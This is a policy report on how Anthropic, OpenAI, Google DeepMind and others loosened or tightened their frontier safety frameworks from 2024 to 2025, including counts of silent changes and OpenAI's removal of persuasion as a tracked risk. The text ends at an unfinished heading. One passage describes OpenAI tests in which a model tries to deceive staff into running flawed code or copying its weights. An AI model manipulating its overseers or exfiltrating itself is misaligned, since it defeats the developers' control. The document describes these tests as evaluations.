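# How AI companies revised their frontier safety frameworks between the Seoul pledge (May 2024) and the EU code (August 2025)

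## Safety frameworks and their revisions from May 2024 to August 2025

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states which abilities would make one of its models too dangerous to release without protective measures, and what the company will do when a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Companies give these frameworks different names. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework.

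The frameworks cover catastrophic risks. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) described these as harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and not possible without it. Companies address misinformation, bias and privacy mostly in other policies.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks of their own. Over the next fifteen months, Anthropic revised its framework three times, OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs once each, and nine other companies published their first. All of this was voluntary, and no regulator had to approve a revision.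 That changed in part in August 2025, when duties under the European Union's AI Act began to apply to the companies that build the most advanced models. Companies entered the new regime with the frameworks they had in force by then, so it matters whether earlier revisions had loosened or tightened their promises.

### The if-then structure

Most of a framework's content is conditional. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of every public version of these documents, traces the description of them as "if-then commitments" to the writer Holden Karnofsky.

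A *capability threshold* is a described level of dangerous ability that serves as the "if" in an if-then commitment. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework (2024) included a threshold for models "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". The company reasoned that amateurs cannot use many dangerous biological agents because they do not know how to acquire and deploy them, and that a model could supply this knowledge through plausible attack strategies or detailed instructions.

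The "then" consists of *safeguards*, measures against the misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires two sets of safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. One has to withstand persistent attempts to get the dangerous help out of the model. The other has to keep criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters and train it to stop refusing requests.

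Testing connects the two halves, because nobody can tell what a model can do just by inspecting it. Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations", tests that a model would pass some way before it reached the threshold, so that the company had time to prepare. It aimed to repeat them at every sixfold increase in *effective compute* and after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, so a more efficient training method counts as more compute even on the same hardware.

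Tests of this kind seldom settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the burden of proof matters a lot. Anthropic's 2025 framework requires the company to show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, or else treat it as having crossed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert review that many governments support, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because internal tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. This evidence comes from the companies' own reports on those models, but it does show that the conditional promise led to action before anyone had proved the danger.

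Google DeepMind and Anthropic also said what they would do if safeguards were not ready in time. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would pause further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. Anthropic committed in its first version to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them.

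OpenAI (2023), a framework labelled "Beta", reached a similar result differently. OpenAI planned to test each model both without safeguards (including versions that its staff had deliberately trained for the misuse in question) and with them. Each test would rate the model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. A model would score High if it gave people with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, meaningfully better help towards creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. OpenAI would release only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored High or below.

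Companies use different terms for their thresholds. Anthropic ties its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 is the next level. Google DeepMind calls a threshold a Critical Capability Level (CCL), and OpenAI's thresholds are the levels High and Critical. Google DeepMind also said it would release some models only after a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, which engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used.

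*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to what already exists, as opposed to the total risk, so it depends on what the company counts as already existing. Anthropic at first measured added risk against search engines and textbooks, and left out other companies' language models to avoid a race to the bottom. By contrast, a *competitor clause* lets a company lower its safeguards if another developer has released a comparable model without them.

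### The Seoul pledge

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul pledge. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory would publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would explain how it had chosen the thresholds and give specific examples, and people inside or outside the company should be able to assess whether a model had breached one. The company would develop and deploy a model further only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below the thresholds. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could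 keep the risk below them.

The pledge is strongly worded but leaves companies a good deal of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, taking advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. There is no penalty for breaking the pledge. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it in the UK government's press release of that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

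The pledge also allows signatories to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", as long as they publish an update with their reasons. Revising a framework is therefore not a breach in itself. A company would depart from the pledge if it dropped its thresholds or its promise to stop, or if it changed its approach without explanation. But a company that gives its reasons in general terms has arguably kept to the wording, even if it doesn't mention particular changes.

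### The EU code

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on providers of the few models advanced enough to carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Thirteen independent experts wrote a code of practice to help providers meet those duties, with input from more than a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, and "the EU code" below refers to the one on safety and security, which concerns catastrophic risk.

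Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are law under the EU AI Act. Signatories can show compliance by following the code. Companies that don't sign must show it some other way, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says they can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The signatories listed in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

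The duties applied from 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026 for new models, with a further year for models already on the market. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), its AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It had also told signatories that it would not necessarily hold incomplete implementation against them at the start.

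Before August 2025, a company that revised its safety framework answered to its board, its staff and whoever read the new text. Under the code, as Zhu notes, a signatory must maintain a safety and security framework and give the AI Office each update. A company that wanted weaker commitments therefore had some reason to adopt them before August 2025. The timing cannot show that any company acted for that reason, but it makes the versions from just before the code worth reading closely.

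### The versions

Three frameworks predate the pledge, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company's later changes are measured against its original framework or a version that replaced it. The dates below for Anthropic's versions are the effective dates from its own list of revisions.

| Date | Who | Text | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Version 1.0 | Baseline |
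| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Beta | Baseline |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Version 1.0 | Baseline |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Seoul pledge | Start of the period |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Version 2.0 | Revision |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Version 2.0 | Revision |
| 20 February 2025 | xAI | Draft | First text |
| February 2025 | Cohere | First version | First text |
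| By March 2025 | Magic, Naver, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Nvidia | First versions | First texts |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Version 2.1 | Revision |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Version 2 | Revision |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Version 2.2 | Revision |
| 10 July 2025 | European Commission | EU code | Publication |
| 2 August 2025 | European Union | AI Act duties for these models | End of the period |

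OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all described their first frameworks as provisional and said from the start that they would revise them. OpenAI called its estimates of where the risk levels lie "speculative". Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory and hoped to have it working by early 2025, when a second version replaced it. After a year of using its first policy, Anthropic reviewed its own record, admitted to a few small lapses, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

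Version numbers are a poor guide to how much changed. Anthropic described version 2.2 of its framework as a minor revision to a footnote, but that footnote determines which insiders the company's security measures have to stop. Version numbers also miss some edits. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with a different text at the same web address or under the same version name.

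Most newcomers published their first frameworks around the Paris deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks that March, the three with baselines and nine newcomers. Bengio and colleagues date more than half of the twelve to 2025, so at least seven of the newcomers must have published between January and March. The newcomers include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the chip maker Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Naver, the Emirati technology group G42, Cohere, which sells models to businesses, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Magic and Nvidia were not among the original sixteen signatories, though four more companies joined the pledge later. METR also mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung, but none from four of the sixteen: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

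Several companies' first frameworks fell short of the Seoul pledge, though they had no earlier version to loosen. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in eight and conditions for halting development in seven. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all three elements, so all the gaps were in newcomers' frameworks. Cohere and Nvidia had none. The counts record only whether each element is present, not how demanding it is. They matter here mainly as background, since a company revising its framework in the spring of 2025 could see that several peers promised less.

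Whether companies loosened their frameworks therefore depends mainly on five revisions, three by Anthropic, one by OpenAI and one by Google DeepMind. Two more versions fall just outside the period, as xAI replaced its draft in August 2025, after the EU duties had begun, and Google DeepMind issued its next version in September. Anthropic has continued to revise its framework, and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

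A *material change* to a safety framework alters what a commitment requires the company to do. Replacing "we will test" with "we may test" is material because the company no longer has to test, whereas renaming its safety levels is not. A material change is a *loosening* if it requires less of the company and a *tightening* if it requires more. One revision can contain both, so the old and new versions have to be compared commitment by commitment.

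Readers usually learn of such changes from the company's own account of the revision, which may be a changelog, a blog post or a marked-up copy of the text. Anthropic began publishing marked-up copies with version 2.2. A *silent change* is a material change that the account does not identify. A company can make one even when it announces the new version prominently and explains at length why it was needed, for example by dropping a promise without mentioning it.

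## What counts as loosening, and what counting the changes shows

A revision can loosen a commitment in one respect and tighten it in another, so Zhu looks at six features of each commitment and treats a change as material if it alters at least one of them. *Scope* is what the commitment covers, such as which models or dangers. The *threshold or trigger* is the event or test result that sets off the duty. The *actor* is whoever must carry it out, including any outsider the company promises to involve. *Strength* is how firmly the company has bound itself. *Disclosure* is what it will publish or show to others. The *consequence* is what it must do once it has a result, such as delaying a release.

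Commitments can be ranked by the strength of their wording. The strongest use "must", "will" or "commit to". Next come "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Plain statements of practice, such as "we test every model before release", also belong in the strongest group, because readers of a policy take them as standing promises. A change to weaker wording is material even if the rest of the sentence stays the same, because a company that only "aims to" test a model can fail to do so without breaking a promise.

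Zhu rejected the simpler method of counting every edit because it would have lumped spelling corrections together with changes of duty. Zhu also rejected looking only at the verbs, because that would have missed changes of scope, actor and consequence, which make up most of the material changes in the study.

### An invented example

Suppose a company's framework reads "We will test every three months", and the next version reads "We aim to test regularly and will publish the results".

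| Feature | Old clause | New clause | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All testing | All testing | Unchanged |
| Threshold or trigger | Every three months | "Regularly" | Looser |
| Actor | The company | The company | Unchanged |
| Strength | "Will" | "Aim to" | Looser |
| Disclosure | None | Results published | Tighter |
| Consequence | None | None | Unchanged |

Under Zhu's rules, this counts as a weakening and is flagged as mixed, like any commitment that moves in both directions. That seems right here, because the company can now go a year without testing and still claim to test regularly, and it can't publish results from tests it hasn't run. But the change would also count as a weakening if the company had moved from testing every three months to every four and agreed to give a regulator all its results, which many people would call a good trade.

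The total also depends on how the text is divided into commitments. Counting testing and publishing as two commitments gives one weakening and one addition, while counting the sentence as a single commitment gives only a weakening. It is therefore better to report the changes in each direction than to combine them into one verdict.

Loosening in this sense isn't always a mistake. Testing an unchanged model every three months may waste staff time that could go to examining a new one.

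### Lost detail, moved text and changed practice

Companies often shorten their frameworks, and a shorter text can be just as binding. Zhu judges whether a deletion loosens a framework by how the old text introduced the deleted detail. If a company promised security tests "including" attacks by outside experts, it guaranteed those attacks, so deleting them is a loosening. If it mentioned the attacks "for example", deleting them leaves the duty to run security tests in place.

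Changes to numbers are harder to classify. In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old text described progress accelerating substantially "(e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024, while the new text refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". Zhu counts this as a weakening. Because the doubling was only an example, the better reason for that judgment is the loss of the dates, which had fixed the baseline. The company can now choose which period to compare with. Losing a detail matters when it would have helped an outsider show that the company had broken a commitment.

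A commitment can also leave the framework and reappear somewhere else. To check for this, Zhu collected nine companion documents and classed a commitment as relocated if it survived only in one of them or in a section of recommendations. The study's totals count relocations as weakenings. This is debatable because, although advice to the industry binds nobody, a separate company policy can bind as firmly as the framework did. But the company can then revise or withdraw that policy on its own. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose changelog lists four versions since December 2025. It has taken the first three off the site that hosted them, so readers can see the changes Anthropic reports but can't check them against the old wording.

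Finally, a company can change what it does without changing the text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the French nonprofit SaferAI, points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and risks, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Comparing versions of the framework would show no loosening at that moment. In principle, a company can also rewrite a promise to match what it was already doing, so that the text loosens while the practice stays the same. Outsiders can learn from comparing texts only what they may hold the company to.

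### How Zhu traced the revisions

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from the twelve companies that had published one, together with each company's own account of every revision. When a company no longer hosted an old file, Zhu usually used a copy from the Internet Archive. Seven of the companies had published at least two versions by September 2026, for a total of nineteen revisions. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions commitment by commitment. Five of the other seven revisions were Anthropic's, published with marked-up copies that show every change. Zhu also did not trace the remaining two, Anthropic's version 2.1 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0.

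The coder started from a list of every commitment in the older version and looked for the passage in the newer version that covered the same subject, wherever it appeared. The coder recorded each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated, and recorded commitments found only in the newer version as added. The twelve revisions produced 710 entries.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out. It is 70% without the mixed changes and 75% without the eight relocations. Nine of the twelve revisions had more weakenings than strengthenings. The 75% does not count the 173 new commitments the companies added.

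That omission affects how to read the figure. The method starts from the old text, so a company that replaces one system of safeguards with another will show many weakened or removed commitments and, in a separate column, many added ones. Early frameworks may also have been unusually strict on paper because companies had little experience carrying them out, in which case companies might have loosened some commitments even while becoming more careful overall. Zhu has no comparable figures from other industries and so can't say whether the share is high for a safety standard in its first years. The figure does show that revisions did not mostly strengthen existing commitments.

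### The revisions before the EU duties

Only three of the traced revisions fall between the Seoul pledge and August 2025. Two are major, Anthropic's version 2.0 and OpenAI's version 2. The third is a minor one by xAI, which posted a first draft on 10 February 2025 and a slightly different one ten days later. Zhu gives the counts for each revision, and the totals in the last row are calculated from those counts.

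| Revision | Commitments in the old text | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, first to second draft | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 156 | 78 | 12 | 32 |

In these three revisions, 78 of the 90 changes to existing commitments (87%) loosened them, a higher share than in the study as a whole. If every added commitment counts as a tightening, the share falls to 78 of 122 (64%). This count favours the companies, because Zhu's definition of a commitment includes sentences with "may", and adding one obliges a company to do very little.

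The revisions also left few of the original commitments intact. Anthropic kept 16 of 73 without material change, and OpenAI kept 9 of 41.

Neither result depends much on borderline choices. Including xAI's August 2025 revision, which fell just outside the period, would add 17 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and 7 additions and bring the two shares to 81% and 61%. Counting mixed changes as weakenings can't explain the pattern either. The twelve revisions contained 54 mixed changes, and even if all of them were in these three revisions, excluding them would leave about two weakenings for each strengthening.

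By contrast, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presents version 2.0 as "a more flexible and nuanced approach" that maintains the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected to the flexibility, saying that employees would now design tests as they went along and send the evidence to a chief executive with strong reasons to release the model. The commenter also wished that Anthropic had said more openly that it was weakening the policy.

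The tally of 79 changes supports the commenter on the direction of most of them, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, which is about one central commitment. To tell whether that commitment survived, someone has to read the clause itself.

### Which changes the companies announced

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would have learned of it. A change is *announced* if that reader would know which commitment changed and in which direction. It is *partially announced* if the company mentioned the kind of commitment but not the direction or substance of the change, and *silent* if the company published an account that didn't mention even the kind of commitment.

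In the invented example, the change would count as announced if the company wrote "we have made our testing schedule more flexible", and as partially announced if it wrote "we have updated our testing schedule". If it wrote only "we will now publish test results", readers would learn about the tightening but not the loosening.

Very general claims don't count. Anthropic's announcement of version 2.0 lists "refined processes" among its key improvements, and the study's rules give a similar phrase as an example of wording from which readers learn nothing about any particular commitment.

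Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what changed, since xAI never published one. Those eight contain 392 material changes, including additions. Of these, 30% were silent if only fully unannounced changes count, and 64% if partially announced ones count too. The higher figure is closer to what readers need, because when a company says only that it "updated" its testing rules, the public still has to compare two long documents to find out which promise changed and in which direction.

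The companies were somewhat better at announcing changes in the revisions from before the EU duties. Anthropic's version 2.0 and OpenAI's version 2 together contain 121 material changes, of which the companies announced 53, partially announced 46 and left 22 silent. The silent share is 56% on the strict reading, which counts partially announced changes as silent, and 18% on the lenient one, which doesn't. Both shares are lower than in the study as a whole. Both companies had published itemised changelogs, Anthropic's with eleven entries and OpenAI's with twelve.

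Itemising changes seems to help companies disclose more of them, though the evidence is thin. Across the eight revisions, companies that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unannounced, while the word count of the account mattered less. On the strict reading, accounts in list form omitted 61% of changes and prose announcements omitted 70%, but Zhu found that a gap of this size could easily be chance. To check the marked-up copies, Zhu traced one later Anthropic revision in full. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the company's changelog and version history announced only three.

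On the strict reading, the study found that 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first comes from Diane Vaughan's work on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which argued that specialisation keeps any single part of an organisation from seeing how far it has drifted. The people who write a changelog would then record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest, whether those weakened or strengthened the framework. The second is that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do, and so describe what they add more readily than what they relax. Zhu thinks the second fits better, because only it predicts that weakenings will be less visible, but draws no conclusion about anyone's intentions.

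The revisions before August 2025 don't show this pattern. Anthropic's version 2.0 is the only one of the eight revisions in which strengthenings went unannounced more often than weakenings (60% against 45%). In OpenAI's version 2, 50% of strengthenings and 63% of weakenings went unannounced, but it contains only two strengthenings. Across both revisions, 7 of 12 strengthenings (58%) and 40 of 77 weakenings (52%) went unannounced, and these numbers are too small to show a difference. They fit Vaughan's explanation at least as well, since both companies left roughly half of all changes unannounced. The study's overall result is therefore not evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI selectively hid loosenings in this period.

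Even for the whole study, the result depends on how partially announced changes are counted. In these, the company named the area of a change but not its direction, and they made up 37% of weakenings but only 22% of strengthenings. That difference produces the gap on the strict reading, which counts them as silent. On the lenient reading, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent, so the gap nearly disappears.

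### How far to trust the counts

Zhu's study counts changes in only two of the five revisions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made in this period, which is its most important gap here. The missing counts for Anthropic's versions 2.1 and 2.2 may not matter much, because those revisions were smaller than version 2.0. But the study also has no count for Google DeepMind's version 2.0, the company's only revision in the period, so it doesn't describe what Google DeepMind did before the EU duties applied.

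Counting also gives every change the same weight. In a 2026 revision, Microsoft went from discussing possible improvements to its framework every six months to doing so every twelve, which counts as one weakening. Anthropic replacing its promise to pause also counts as one. By this measure, a revision with forty small relaxations would look worse than one with a single change that removed the central promise.

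A Claude model first coded all 710 entries under written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. This was followed by three more runs by the same model, a blind recoding of the 249 disputed entries and a check by two other Claude models. Zhu, who wrote the rules and held the hypothesis being tested, was the only human coder. All the models come from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study.

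There is no obvious sign that this helped Anthropic. Its two traced revisions, versions 2.0 and 3.0, have a higher share of weakenings (103 of 117) than the other companies' revisions (127 of 189). This is only weak reassurance, because a human coder might have found an even higher share. The study's files are public and include a sample prepared for independent coders, so someone could test this.

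In the checks on a sample of fifty changes, the two other Claude models agreed almost perfectly with the study's coding of whether a change was material and whether it weakened or strengthened the commitment. They classed 77% and 78% of the changes as weakenings, compared with 85% in the study's coding. But agreement on whether the company had announced the change fell below the level that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. Most of those disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced.

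The lenient rate of silence fell from 53% before the disputed entries were rechecked to 30% at the end, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The direction of the changes is therefore a fairly safe finding and the strict rate is a reasonable estimate, but the lenient rate is much less certain.

### What a score can show

Most outside assessments score the frameworks rather than count changes to them. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process, and these four areas count equally. On each criterion a company could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

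Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision found anywhere for each criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is any good, and that they can't see practices the company keeps to itself.

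Such a score rates a framework as it stands, so a company can loosen its framework and still have the best one. Anthropic's 34%, the highest score of the twelve, is for version 2.2 of its policy, the last one before the EU duties, and it comes after a revision with 47 weakenings. The score compares Anthropic with other companies, while the count of weakenings compares it with its own earlier promises.

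One could compare two versions of a framework by scoring both on the same criteria. The invented company would lose marks for how often it tests, a criterion on which Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. It would gain marks for publishing its results. Depending on the weights, its total could rise, fall or stay the same, so the total might not show that the company had loosened its testing schedule.

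A rubric can even reward loosening. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. One is feasibility, or how hard it would be for the company to meet its commitments. Including it makes sense because a promise that nobody can keep offers little protection, but a company could also improve its feasibility grade by promising less.

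Comparisons over time are less reliable when the method changes. SaferAI published its first ratings in 2024, and new ones on the 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower the second time, but not necessarily because of their revisions. Stelling and colleagues explain that the first ratings considered every public document, including research papers and reports on particular models, while the later ones considered only the framework. A company that published a lot outside its framework could therefore score lower without changing the framework.

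Scores also depend on what the graders include. Google DeepMind scores one point below Meta in the SaferAI paper but far above it in the ratings of AI Lab Watch, another assessor, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on explicit commitments, where Meta does comparatively well.

Meta is a later example of a company whose rank did not follow a change in one of its promises. In April 2026, it replaced its rule against releasing high-risk models with one that allows release once safeguards have reduced the risk. Three months later, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The graders need not have made a mistake, since Meta also strengthened 13 commitments and added 57 in the same revision. Axios'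 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also describes the index as having 37 indicators, which draw on research, company disclosures and a survey as well as policies. The rise reflects Meta's standing among nine companies and does not show whether its rule on release became weaker.

### New text under an old version number

Both scores and comparisons depend on each version number referring to one text. In nine cases, the company had replaced the file but kept the version number. Most of these replacements were harmless. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, Microsoft repaired a badly rendered document, and Anthropic added a link to its changelog. Magic updated the scores of rival models that it had used to explain one of its triggers, but did not change the trigger.

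Zhu found material changes only in Meta's file. Meta dated version 1.1 of its framework 3 February 2025. By 28 March, it had changed the text but kept the same version number and date, and it had published no account of the change. One edit narrowed the scope of the whole framework. The February text covered models that would match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The March text dropped "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that were only as capable as the best existing ones. This is a clear loosening, because it exempts those models from everything else in the document.

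The other material edit changed the condition under which Meta would withhold a model. The February text referred to a model's contribution to "a catastrophic outcome", and the March text to "a threat scenario", meaning one of the specific routes to such an outcome that Meta describes. This change is hard to classify as a loosening or a tightening. The new rule is easier to apply because a specific scenario is easier to compare with test results, but it might not cover a model that helped cause a catastrophe by a route Meta hadn't described.

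Zhu judged a third edit immaterial. Meta's criteria require a catastrophic outcome to be "net new", and the company changed "i.e." to "e.g." before the list of ways an outcome could be new. That turned a complete list into a set of examples, which if anything widened the range of outcomes that could qualify.

The version number of Meta's framework doesn't distinguish these texts. AGORA, a public collection of AI policy documents, lists *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* with the February date, which fits both. Zhu dealt with the problem by storing each file with a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes whenever the file does. Anyone who compares or scores frameworks needs a similar record, or at least the date they downloaded the text.

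## Which dangers a framework covers

A company's promises on testing and safeguards apply only to the dangers its framework lists. When a company takes a danger off the list, it no longer has to test for that danger or hold back a model that would do badly on those tests, even if the rest of the framework stays the same.

OpenAI's Beta framework and the first version of Google DeepMind's framework both covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and AI that can keep itself running without people. Of the three companies with early frameworks, only OpenAI also gave persuasion its own category, which it removed in April 2025.

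### Persuasion in OpenAI's Beta

The persuasion category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered the risk that model-generated content would change what people believe or do. Persuading someone usually takes effort, such as holding a long conversation or producing a polished podcast. OpenAI worried that a model could produce equally convincing material with almost no effort, so it graded the risk by comparing models with human persuaders.

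| Level | How persuasive the model is | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a random person | Works like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for scams and campaigns |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
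| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Could help to control nation-states and extract secrets |

OpenAI had taken the danger of AI persuasion seriously from the start. While the company was still writing the Beta version of its framework, OpenAI's Aleksander Madry listed "individualized persuasion" among four priority areas in a statement that Senator Chuck Schumer's office published. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, The Decoder reported.

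Some of the Beta's sample tests would measure whether a model's articles, or long chats with a "digital friend", shifted people's political views more than human writers or friends did. Others would check whether a model could raise charitable donations, persuade people to install a browser extension or trick staff into typing their passwords on a fake page. In two of the tests, the model would try to talk OpenAI's employees into running code with a hidden flaw or copying its weights. OpenAI included these two because it counted deception and social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information) as forms of persuasion.

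OpenAI's first worked example in the Beta is a newly trained model rated High on persuasion. In the example, the company holds the model back until safeguards reduce the risk to Medium, tightens security so that foreign disinformation groups cannot steal it, and asks outside auditors to check the result if it can find qualified ones. In practice, OpenAI rated two 2024 models, GPT-4o and o1, Medium on persuasion, which was low enough for release.

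### The five tests of version 2

Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability only if the resulting risk passes five tests, which the company says Meta's framework helped to inform. The risk must be *plausible*, with an identifiable causal route from the AI to severe harm, and *measurable*, so that tests can closely track the potential for that harm. It must be *severe*, meaning that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be *net new*, meaning that people could not achieve the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it.

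OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but it does not say which ones persuasion fails. The table shows how each criterion applies to persuasion and to biological weapons, which OpenAI still tracks.

| Test | Biological weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass: a model coaches a novice through making a known agent | Pass, though the route to mass death or loss is longer |
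| Measurable | Partial: tests cover each stage of making a weapon, but nobody can test an attack | Partial: tests can show changed opinions or donations, but not a changed election |
| Severe | Pass: an epidemic could kill thousands or more | Disputed: political harm alone does not count |
| Net new | Pass: few novices could do this in 2021 | Pass on cost: convincing, personal content becomes almost free |
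| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass: nobody can recall a contagious agent | Disputed: influence builds slowly, and people can sometimes reverse it |

Persuasion meets the severity test and the last test least well. A stolen election counts as severe harm only if it leads to deaths or losses on the required scale. Fraud could cause such losses more directly, because millions of cheap, well-targeted scams could in principle add up to hundreds of billions of dollars. But OpenAI used a similar definition of catastrophe in the Beta, with "many individuals" in place of thousands, and still listed persuasion. The main change in version 2 is that every category must now meet the definition.

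On the last test, the answer depends on the harm. People can correct a false belief, and a platform can remove a propaganda campaign, but a war or a seizure of power that propaganda helped to bring about is much harder to undo. Successful persuasion can also make people less willing to repair the damage, since those who have changed their minds may not think there is any.

OpenAI was more lenient with AI self-improvement, which it does track. It describes a rapid acceleration in AI abilities with "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which is at least as vague as the route from mass manipulation to mass harm. One defense of this difference is that faster AI progress could overwhelm a company's oversight of every other danger. But the five tests leave a lot to judgment, and someone else could apply them to the same facts and keep persuasion on the list.

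### Where OpenAI moved the risk

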